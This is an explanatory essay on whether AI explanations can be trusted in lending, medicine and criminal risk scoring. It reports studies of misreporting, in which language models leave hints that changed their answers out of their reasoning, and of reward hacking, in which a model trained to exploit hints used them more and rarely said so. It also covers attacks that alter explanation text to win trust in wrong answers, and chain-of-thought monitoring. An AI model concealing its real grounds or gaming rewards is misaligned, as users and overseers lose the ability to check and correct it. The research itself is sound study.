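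If biased explanations mean that fewer good applicants are denied loans, there is a case for using them. But the same program can serve either purpose, and a loan officer probably couldn't tell which, since participants rated both versions much like genuine explanations. The bank could instead openly show the officer the combined answer as the recommendation. Li and Yin compared their altered explanations only with SHAP and LIME, so they didn't test whether this would work equally well. It might not, because people often ignore good advice.

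### Arguments for false claims

A language model can write a whole argument, which can persuade people in more ways than a list of scores can. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 people to rate 20 statements each, either trivia or news headlines, from "definitely false" to "definitely true". An AI system then labelled each statement true or false, and participants could change their rating. Some participants received only this verdict, and others also received an explanation. Everyone received a mixture of honest and deceptive feedback.

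"Deceptive" here means that the explanation gave reasons to think a true statement was false or a false one was true. The term doesn't imply intent, and Danry and colleagues point out that a language model can also produce such explanations by mistake.

When the AI system was wrong about a headline, adding an explanation made people believe false headlines more and true headlines less than the verdict alone did. The verdict was equally wrong in both cases, so this is direct evidence that the explanation has its own influence.

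Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. This result is harder to interpret than the comparison with bare verdicts, because an honest explanation will often support what someone already believes, which leaves little room for a change of mind. An argument for a false claim is more likely to contradict that belief.

Neither cognitive reflection, the tendency to stop and question the first answer that comes to mind, nor people's level of trust in AI reliably protected them. But people found explanations less credible when the reasons did not support the conclusion, and these explanations had less effect on their beliefs. Danry and colleagues therefore recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments.

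Training in logic would help a loan officer who is given an explanation such as "most people who default have missed payments, and this applicant has missed payments, so she will default". The conclusion doesn't follow, because most people who miss payments may still repay. But if the explanation is that everyone who misses two payments defaults, and the applicant has missed two, the argument is valid, and the officer has to know that its premise is false. Training in logic would also protect the officer less if language models made fewer logical mistakes.

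Checking the individual facts may not be enough either. In an example from Danry and colleagues, a chatbot names two processes used to make vaccines to support the claim that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. Both processes exist, but there is no evidence that they produce significant greenhouse gas emissions.

### Measuring trust in wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, treat explanations as a security problem. Their attacker wants people to accept wrong answers and can influence the text that explains the AI's answer, but can't change the question, the answer or the options on the screen. The attacker could do this by tampering with the language model's instructions or training, or with the software that carries its text to the user. Their examples are a hospital's decision support tool and a financial assistant.

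An attacker who uses explanations to manipulate people doesn't need to cause new errors, since every real system already makes some. The attack makes people less likely to catch those errors.

To measure the danger, Fan and colleagues define a trust miscalibration gap. For a question q and a style of explanation s, it is:

ΔT(q, s) = average of T(u, q, e_A) − average of T(u, q, e_B)

T is how much a user u trusts the answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and both averages are over users. The adversarial explanation e_A is written in style s to persuade people of a wrong answer, and e_B is the benign explanation. If people could always tell the difference, the gap would be strongly negative. A gap near zero means they trust wrong answers about as much as right ones, and a positive gap means they trust wrong answers more.

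The researchers recruited 205 people from a US university and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each answered 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects from mathematics to medicine. The AI system answered 10 of them correctly and 30 incorrectly, and explained each answer in a few sentences. Participants rated their trust in each of the system's answers and said what that trust was based on.

| Answers | Trust when right | Trust when wrong | Gap |
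|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.75 | 4.38 | −0.37 |
| Trust based on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 | −0.06 |
| Trust based on own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 | −1.29 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 | −1.29 |
| Hard questions | 4.52 | 4.72 | +0.20 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 | +0.51 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 | −1.12 |

Fan and colleagues stress that people reported nearly identical trust in right and wrong answers. That is true of the roughly 65 per cent of answers where participants said they relied on the explanation, and of the smaller share where they said they relied on their trust in the AI system itself. In that smaller share, trust averaged 4.03 for wrong answers and 3.98 for right ones. Across all answers, participants trusted the wrong ones significantly less, though the difference was small for a seven-point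 scale.

The results for hard questions and for medicine are more worrying, because people need advice most when they can't judge the answer themselves. Knowledge helped people a great deal when they used it, so a doctor may do better than these participants on a medical question. A loan officer's knowledge helps less in predicting whether a borrower will default.

The explanations that people trusted most tended to read like ordinary expert writing, and people generally trusted flattering or emotional language less than a neutral tone. An officer who watches for flattery would therefore miss the explanations most likely to mislead her. The detailed ranking of styles is less reliable because one combination appears twice with different scores.

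### Who was most affected?

Fan and colleagues conclude that the most vulnerable people were those who were younger, had less formal education or already trusted AI. But average trust in wrong answers varied little with education, from 4.31 among people with doctorates or professional degrees to 4.53 among those with some college education. Graduates were better at telling right answers from wrong ones mainly because they trusted right answers more. Their trust in wrong answers was 0.53 to 0.57 points lower than their trust in right ones, compared with 0.19 and 0.26 points lower for the two groups without a bachelor's degree.

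Age shows a similar pattern. People aged 18 to 24 had a gap of only −0.13, which could be chance. People aged 55 to 64 trusted wrong answers more than any other age group did, at an average of 4.74, and trusted right answers even more. The group aged 65 and over had a gap of −1.02, but it contained only five people. Earlier attitudes to AI made a clearer difference. Average trust in wrong answers was 4.80 among people who somewhat trusted AI beforehand, compared with 3.86 among those who somewhat distrusted it.

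Experience during the study helped only a little. Average trust fell from about 4.9 at the start to 4.5 near the end, even though three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

These results are all trust ratings, and participants didn't have to act on them. The average of 4.38 is just above the middle of the scale, so it doesn't show how many people would have accepted a wrong answer if they had to choose. Participants also had no patient or applicant to worry about. Fan and colleagues think the effect could be larger in real use, where people are under time pressure, but professional responsibility could make it smaller. They note that the explanations crafted by Lakkaraju and Bastani misled experts, so expertise doesn't fully protect people.

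The experiment also can't show how much the explanations added, because right answers came with valid explanations and wrong answers with misleading ones. Participants never saw the same wrong answer without an explanation. Danry and colleagues made that comparison for news headlines. Li and Yin's experiment is better evidence about decisions, because it kept the recommendations fixed.

### How does honest persuasion differ from manipulation?

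Carli, Najjar and Calvaresi, in *Risk and Exposure of XAI in Persuasion and Argumentation*, accept that explanations can protect people. A user who knows why a system made a recommendation may spot an error, claim compensation for harm or make a freer choice. But an explanation protects her only if she understands it and thinks about it, and it can itself be used to manipulate her. Carli and colleagues also argue, as Klenk did with his example of the guilt trip, that manipulation can succeed even when it is disclosed. They therefore consider rules based on transparency and informed consent inadequate.

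On their account, a persuader starts from a goal the user has stated and offers her evidence she is free to reject. Afterwards, she can retrace how she reached her decision. A manipulated user may be unable to do this, or may not recognise the reasons as her own.

This distinction is appealing but would be hard to test by asking the officer. In the experiment with switched photographs, people fluently explained choices they had never made. An officer steered by an altered explanation could probably likewise give a sensible account of her decision.

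Carli and colleagues also describe three situations that count as manipulation, which don't depend on what the user remembers. In lending, where the bank and the vendor have agreed on accurate decisions as the goal, they would look like this:

- The system pursues accurate decisions, but its explanations are false or biased.
- The explanations are true, but the system pursues something else, such as more accepted recommendations.
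- The explanations are false or biased, and the system also pursues something else.

By this standard, Li and Yin's beneficial explanations are manipulative even though they improve decisions. That seems right, because the reasons are invented. But the standard is too broad, since it would also cover an explanation program that is merely inaccurate. As safeguards, Carli and colleagues propose characteristics that keep an explanation from being manipulative, and legal principles for judging such systems before and after use. If resources are limited, they would rather make a system safe than fully transparent.

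An explanation's fluency doesn't show whether it is honest or manipulative, but an honest explanation should persuade people more when the recommendation is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a vendor tries two styles of explanation on 1,000 files, and the system's recommendation is right for 900 of them.

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations that officers accept | 810 (90%) | 855 (95%) |
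| Wrong recommendations that officers accept | 40 (40%) | 85 (85%) |
| Total accepted | 850 | 940 |
| Right decisions | 870 | 870 |

Both styles lead to the same number of right decisions, and both could consist entirely of true sentences. But officers catch 60 of the system's mistakes with style A and only 15 with style B. A vendor paid for each accepted recommendation would choose B. B is then manipulative because the vendor chose it for winning agreement.

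A bank can't identify manipulation from these figures alone. Officers in a hurry might accept 85 per cent of wrong recommendations even with an honest explanation, and Li and Yin's beneficial explanations could produce figures like those for style A even though a program made them up. The bank would also have to compare the explanations with the model's behaviour, and ask the vendor which versions it tried and why it kept this one.

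Personalised explanations make the question harder. According to Li and Yin, Vivian Lai and colleagues found in 2023 that people agreed with an AI model more often when its explanations matched their own reasoning. Yang, Kagawa and Baba warn in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (2026) that matching explanations to a user's criteria can steer her decisions, especially if the explanations are inaccurate but plausible. An officer who cares most about job history will find an explanation easier to use if it starts with job history, and that explanation is honest if the model relied on it. If the model ignored job history, the explanation reflects only her own priorities. She could learn something by comparing explanations with a colleague who received different reasons for the same recommendation, although both sets of reasons might be true.

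## Can a language model's account of its own reasoning be trusted?

When a language model advises a loan officer, it usually writes both the recommendation and the explanation. Premise 2 requires the explanation to show the real grounds, and premise 4 requires that no person or training process has shaped it to win agreement. Both premises therefore depend on the same system. If training on people's approval has made the model's recommendations more convincing than they deserve, it may have made its explanations too convincing as well. In experiments, language models often leave out of their explanations something that changed their answer, although the measured rate varies widely with the model and the method.

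### Reasons written before and after the answer

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. The model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning can influence the answer. In the notation of the loan example, the model reads the file x, writes reasoning c, and then produces the recommendation ŷ from both.

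If the officer receives "decline" and then asks why, the order is reversed. The model first produces ŷ from x, then writes the explanation e from x and ŷ. This explanation is post hoc because it comes from a further calculation that has to fit an answer the model has already given.

A chain of thought is written before the answer, but it can still work like a post hoc explanation. After the model reads the file, its internal state may already favour "decline" so strongly that it would give the same answer whatever reasoning it wrote first. The officer can't rule this out just because the reasoning appears before the answer.

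How the model learned to reason also matters. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a user asks an ordinary model to think step by step, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful as the rest of its output. Developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding the final answer, so there is less pressure on the reasoning to look good, and it can serve as working memory. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for a reasoning model's chain of thought than for a justification that an officer asks for afterwards.

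### The hint test

Researchers can't read a model's real grounds off its text, but they can plant an influence and see whether the text mentions it. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Select the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
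4. Count how many of those cases acknowledge the hint in the reasoning.

The result is a simple fraction:

acknowledgement rate = switches that acknowledge the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, adding hints leaves the model's answer unchanged on 70, changes it to the hinted answer on 24, and changes it to some other answer on 6. If the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint in 6 of the 24 cases, the acknowledgement rate is 6 ÷ 24 = 25 per cent. In the other 18 cases, the model gives different grounds for an answer that the hint apparently caused.

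Some of those switches may have happened by chance. With four options, a model that changes its answer can move to the hinted option or to one of two others. There were 6 switches to the other two, so there might have been about 3 to the hinted option even if the hint had no effect. In those cases the model would have had no influence to acknowledge, so the test may make it look slightly less faithful than it is.

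Testing whether a model acknowledges planted hints covers only the influences that researchers think to plant. A lending assistant could acknowledge every hint about a professor and still not mention that an applicant's home address affected its decision.

### How often do models mention the hint?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who gave models prompts containing example multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for new questions, even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks. The models defended their wrong answers in detail but never mentioned the order of the options.

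In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints that changed their answers. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude did so only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long rationale does not show that a model is being open about its reasoning. The researchers also found that when training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it used them more but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

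Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions from academic tests. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and 10,276 of them changed the model's answer. Young then used two automated methods to check whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to a phrase search and three other models |
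|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint. The phrase search counted reasoning as faithful if it mentioned what the professor believed, while Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. If a model mentioned the professor's belief but claimed to have reached the same answer independently, the phrase search would count its reasoning as faithful, but Claude might not.

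By Claude's assessment, the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better. Three studies of the same model, DeepSeek-R1, found rates of 39, 59 and about 75 per cent. Young thinks his figure is higher than Anthropic's partly because his hints were more explicit and his definition of acknowledgement was broader. None of these numbers measures a model's faithfulness in general.

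The low rates for the first two hints in the table are worrying for a loan officer, because those hints resemble social pressure. An officer who says an application looks fine to her gives the assistant a hint much like the professor's. If the assistant then recommends approval, its reasoning may cite only the applicant's income.

Young also compared the chain of thought with the final text addressed to the user. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final texts did. For GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, although the final texts may simply leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an officer whose software shows only the final text will usually not learn about the hint.

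### Without planted hints, and in medicine

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions with no added hints. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is giving the same answer to contradictory questions and justifying each with a different argument. Suppose a loan officer asks a lending assistant whether applicant A is a safer borrower than B, and it says yes, citing A's income. If it also says yes when she asks whether B is safer than A, citing B's job history, something other than these facts must have influenced at least one answer. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

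Researchers have found similar problems with medical questions. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested three leading commercial models by adding hints, changing the answers' positions, and removing facts that the reasoning had cited. It reports that the models' explanations were systematically unfaithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) used 150 questions from US medical licensing exams and found that explanations were often less causally faithful for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

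A model that has learned an answer well may give it even without the symptom that its explanation cites. Barez and colleagues discuss a similar case in arithmetic. If someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, the model still answers 12, because it can reach the answer in other ways. A hospital therefore can't infer from a model's good exam results that its explanations are faithful.

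### Unfaithful or incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A language model calculates many things in parallel, and a readable account has to leave most of them out. The written reasoning might omit the hint and still contain steps that contributed to the answer.

To test this, they replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it. The answer changed for more than 20 per cent of the texts in many of their settings, and for 60 per cent in one.

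They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the reasoning. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after question x and reasoning c, and let xₕ and cₕ be the question with the hint and the reasoning that the model writes in response to it. Then:

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

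| Question | Reasoning | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 40% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 35% |

The direct effect is 30 points and the indirect effect is 25. The reasoning in the last row never mentions the hint but still pushes the model towards the hinted answer. Zaman and Srivastava found clear indirect effects of this kind for the professor hint in all three small models they tested first, and in several settings with two larger ones.

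This is good evidence against dismissing all such reasoning as a story made up after the decision, but it doesn't help the loan officer much. Suppose her remark leads the assistant to write reasons for approval, and those reasons lead it to recommend approval. The reasons affected the recommendation, but she still doesn't know that her remark produced them. The explanation therefore fails premise 2, because it leaves out the decisive ground.

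Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question 128 times, and estimated the chance that at least one of several attempts would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this chance rose to almost 90 per cent over 16 attempts for one small model, but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two small models. They see the increase as a sign that the models can report the hint but often don't. However, a model that mentions the hint only 10 per cent of the time has about an 81 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. An officer normally reads only one rationale, so she would have a 10 per cent chance of seeing the hint mentioned.

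The automated judge in these experiments was also unreliable. It found only 31 per cent of the texts that mentioned a hint, and only 36 per cent of the texts it flagged actually mentioned one. The researchers repeated some of the tests using only texts without any of the hint's words, and their conclusions stayed the same.

### Checking the account against the calculation

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's account of its reasoning with its internal calculation. In the best-known example, described in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the underlying research.

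To add two numbers, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit. If the estimate is in the nineties and the last digits, 6 and 9, add up to a number ending in 5, the answer must be 95. But when someone asks the model how it got 95, it describes the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, write down 5 and carry the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

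The explanation, which the model gives only after someone asks, describes a correct method but not the one the model used. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence of another unfamiliar method in three mid-sized models. These models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral and seem to add by manipulating it.

Anthropic's researchers look for such paths by identifying patterns of activity that correspond to concepts and tracing how these patterns influence one another. They can also change a pattern to see whether the output changes. When Claude names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a pattern for Texas becomes active. If the researchers replace it with the pattern for California, the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, which is strong evidence that the model was using Texas as an intermediate step.

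This method can also expose an unfaithful chain of thought. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, its reasoning matched an internal step that computed the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, its reasoning sometimes described a calculation that the researchers found no trace of inside the model. When they hinted at the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and made up steps that led to that answer.

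However, the method captures only a fraction of the model's calculation. People also needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words, which is too slow for a loan officer with forty files to clear.

### Reading words that the model didn't write

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a way to list concepts that are active inside a model. Their "Jacobian lens" measures how a small change in the model's internal state at one layer would affect what it goes on to write. For layer ℓ, it calculates:

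J_ℓ = average of ( ∂h_final ÷ ∂h_ℓ )

Here h_ℓ is the internal state at that layer, and h_final is the state the model uses to choose its words. The researchers average over a thousand prompts so the result reflects what a state generally leads the model to write, rather than its effect in one conversation. For a new state, the lens produces a ranked list of words that the state makes more likely.

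These words don't have to appear in the output. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted. In a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of its reward model, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". If a lending assistant cited missed payments in its rationale while the lens showed the name of the applicant's neighbourhood, the bank would have good reason to investigate.

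The neighbourhood's absence from the list would prove much less than its presence. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it misses many important ones. Much of a model's processing also takes place outside the part that the lens reads, so the address could affect the recommendation without appearing on the list.

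*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a related technique to record a model's internal processing as it writes each token. The researchers train a program on these records to recognise unfaithful reasoning, and report that the method works across different datasets and types of model. Hospitals can't yet rely on a similar method. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found one medical study, by Afolabi and colleagues, that removes reasoning steps one at a time to see whether the answer changes, but no clinical work that compares a model's stated reasoning with its internal representations.

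### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues say that a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, is not by itself an explanation of how the model reached that answer. In their view, a faithful explanation must follow sound reasoning, consist of steps that affect the answer, and disclose all the relevant causes. If replacing a statement in the reasoning with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, the statement was irrelevant. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

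Korbak and colleagues accept that chains of thought are incomplete but want to use them anyway. They are mainly interested in monitoring, in which an automated system reads an AI agent's reasoning and flags signs that it intends to misbehave. A monitor can be useful even if it misses some cases. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both papers, and their positions are compatible because catching some misbehaviour is much less demanding than explaining every answer.

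The best argument for trusting a chain of thought applies to difficult tasks. Nearly all leading models can perform only a limited number of successive steps before they have to write something down. For longer problems they must write intermediate results into the text and read them back, so at least some of the real reasoning has to appear there. This makes the chain of thought more trustworthy for a long plan or a complicated proof. Predicting whether a borrower will default may not require one, because a model could recognise a pattern in the loan file without writing anything. The argument is therefore weakest for these predictions, which are the outputs a loan officer finds hardest to check.

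Korbak and colleagues also warn that training could make the reasoning reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. This may happen if developers reward reasoning for looking good, or if raters see it and prefer answers with attractive reasoning. The paper takes no position on whether developers should show chains of thought to users, because users could report problems but companies would also come under pressure to make the reasoning look safe.

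A law requiring vendors to show officers the model's reasoning could create the same pressure, because it would give vendors a motive to train the model to write reasoning that officers like. If vendors did this, the rule meant to protect officers would cause Premise 4 to fail.

Newer models can be harder to monitor than older ones. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its flagship model GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

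### What a doctor or official can do with a rationale

Some researchers think a rationale can be useful even if it is unfaithful. In an example that Barez and colleagues discuss, a model gets a diagnosis right by copying similar cases from its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation still helps the doctor verify the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues object that the doctor may trust the model too much and that the explanation could hide a bias.

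A model's rationale for a diagnosis is more useful to a doctor the more of it she can check. If the rationale for pneumonia is a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray, she can look for all three and judge from her training whether they support the diagnosis. She should also look for findings that count against it, which the rationale may have left out. If the evidence supports pneumonia, it matters little how the model arrived at the diagnosis. She can't do this with Deep Patient's predictions of schizophrenia, because nobody knows which findings ought to support them.

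When a US bank refuses someone credit, Regulation B requires the reasons it gives to be the real factors in the decision. A bank that copied a language model's rationale into the refusal letter wouldn't know whether it had met that requirement.

In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater and Simon Myers recommend questioning an AI system the way people question each other, by asking for justifications, changing an assumption and pointing out contradictions. They admit that a system could pass all these checks and still be deceptive.

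The same model also generates the answers to such questions. If an officer asks whether it would still refuse the applicant at another address, its answer is a prediction about its own behavior and may be wrong. She would learn more by rerunning the file with a different address in a new conversation.

A doctor who wants a second opinion from a model should ask for it before giving her own. If she first writes that she suspects pneumonia, she gives the model a hint, as researchers do in the second step of the hint test. If the model then agrees and cites the X-ray, she can't tell whether the X-ray or her remark produced the agreement.

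## What can protect high-stakes decisions when explanations fall short?

A bank that can't count on a system's explanations can still protect its decisions by using a model simple enough to need no separate explanation, testing the system's answers, changing when and how the officer sees them, or setting up audits and appeals. None of these blocks every route to cognitive hacking.

### A reoffending score with five lines

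*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) describes a program that learns small points tables from data. One table estimates how likely a prisoner is to be arrested within three years of release.

| Fact about the prisoner | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 more |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
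| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

The risks follow a simple formula:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1 − score))

A hypothetical prisoner is 24 and has three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance. He gets one point for his arrests and one for his age, so his score is 2 and his risk is 73.1 per cent. His risk would fall to 50 per cent if he left prison after his 25th birthday, or if two of the arrests belonged to someone else and were removed from his record.

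The table is the whole model, so a judge who reads it has a completely faithful explanation. She can also see what it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current offence. Rudin says that COMPAS, the secret commercial model, omits this too, and she suspects that many judges don't know.

Rudin gives an even shorter model, which another program learned from Florida data. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years, using the first rule that applies:

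1. A man aged 18 to 20: predict an arrest.
2. Anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences: predict an arrest.
3. Anyone with more than three prior offences: predict an arrest.
4. Everyone else: predict no arrest.

If each of the 24-year-old's arrests counts as a prior offence, this list predicts no arrest, while the points table puts his risk at 73 per cent. The two models cover different periods, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a judge could understand both and still not know which to rely on.

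The program finds its list by minimising this sum:

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce error by at least one percentage point to be included. Searching for the best list can take an enormous amount of computation, but it took less than a minute for the Florida data.

Rudin reports that the list is about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks enter each factor wrongly 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of its questionnaires contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). For a model with three inputs, the figure is about 3 per cent.

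### Do simple models cost accuracy?

Schneier worries that forcing AI systems to explain themselves might make their decisions worse. But Rudin argues that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as loan files. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on the same data. Interpretable models also helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than switching algorithms did.

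A recent test from Catalonia supports her. Prisons there have used a risk assessment system called RisCanvi since 2009. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, trained new models on a much larger set of records and tested them on 1,881 people who left prison in 2019. They compared a points-based model with CatBoost, a black-box method that combines many decision trees. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy for people who return to prison and its accuracy for those who don't.

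| Model | Wrongly flagged, of those who don't reoffend | Missed, of those who do | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as used now | 5.2% | 84.3% | 55.3% |
| CatBoost | 46.6% | 12.1% | 70.7% |
| Points-based model | 43.0% | 17.0% | 70.0% |

The points-based model does almost as well as CatBoost. Only unfavourable facts can add points, so a prisoner can't get a worse score for making progress in rehabilitation. But reoffending is hard to predict even when we know exactly how a model works, and both new models wrongly flag more than four in ten of the people who don't reoffend.

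Black boxes do better in larger comparisons. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods on 51 tabular datasets, and linear models, which include scorecards, come far below the leaders. The leaders have since pulled further ahead. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a large pretrained model that comes only 11th of 99 on the same benchmark, but its rating still implies that it would beat a random forest, an older black-box method, about 98 per cent of the time.

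These ratings are based on how often a model wins, not on the margin. A model that was only slightly better on every dataset would get a very high rating, so the rankings don't show how much accuracy a bank would lose by using a scorecard.

The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model seems to vary greatly from task to task. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared linear models with additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature and sometimes for pairs of features. On a large set of diabetes data, the linear model ranked a random patient with the condition above a random person without it 82.5 per cent of the time, compared with 83.2 per cent for the best additive model. For predicting bicycle rentals, where features interact strongly, the typical error was 142 for the linear model, about 100 for additive models with one curve per feature, and 49 for the best model that also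 used pairs. The review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which black boxes were more accurate than interpretable models, but by a limited margin.

Some models considered interpretable are also hard to interpret. Koike points out that the curves in the best additive models can be so irregular that practitioners can't check them against what they know. He proposes building models from a few smooth, simple shapes. In his tests, these models were about as accurate as standard additive models, but they still used 15 shapes, which is a lot for a loan officer to consider for each file.

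In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions, the kind a lender needs, so a bank has to try several on its own records. Rudin suggests requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. This rule seems sensible because it would show how much accuracy the bank would gain from the black box before anyone has to accept its drawbacks.

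### Images and text

A scorecard needs facts as input, so it can't work directly from the pixels of a photograph. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, argues that researchers have made image classifiers much more interpretable without losing accuracy, even on difficult benchmarks. But "interpretable" usually means less for an image classifier than for a scorecard. For instance, a network might compare parts of a scan with parts of earlier scans, but a doctor still couldn't do its calculation on paper, as they could with a scorecard.

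Even this could expose serious faults. Rudin describes a medical network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which referred to the type of equipment, not the patient's lungs. A doctor who could see what the network was comparing would probably have noticed.

Language models have no comparably simple form. A bank could use one for a narrower job, such as finding the applicant's income and length of employment in her documents, and use a scorecard for the recommendation. The officer could then check each fact against the page it came from. This works only if the decision can be made from a list of facts, so it wouldn't replace a chatbot used to debate a difficult diagnosis.

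### Choosing between equally good models

A vendor using interpretable models can still influence the reasons people see by choosing which model to use. Singh and Castillo collected 78 points-based models with similar accuracy. Two models picked at random gave the same result for 91 per cent of people but weighted the same facts quite differently. A vendor could pick the model whose reasons users were least likely to question, and those reasons would still be true of that model.

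More data may reduce this freedom. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) reports that the points-table program produced the same table almost every time when researchers trained it on different portions of a large Kentucky dataset.

Singh and Castillo propose to take the choice away from the institution by giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models assigns. They describe this as a built-in appeal, because a prisoner would otherwise have to know that a more favourable model existed before he could ask for it. Balanced accuracy was 70.6 per cent, about the same as before, but the kinds of mistake changed. In the test group, 29 per cent of people reoffended, so for every 1,000 people the mistakes would be roughly:

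| | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| One points-based model | 305 | 49 |
| Lowest of the 78 scores | 197 | 90 |

The policy spares 108 people a wrong label but misses 41 more who go on to reoffend. Whether that is an improvement depends on how society weighs a longer sentence against a new crime, which can't be determined by measuring accuracy.

### Checking the answer instead of the reasons

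If a bank needs a black-box model, it can test how often the model's answers are right, but the test only covers conditions like those in the test data. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that learns to find flooded buildings in images of Houston and may fail in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. A lender whose system learned from a period of low unemployment has the same problem in a recession.

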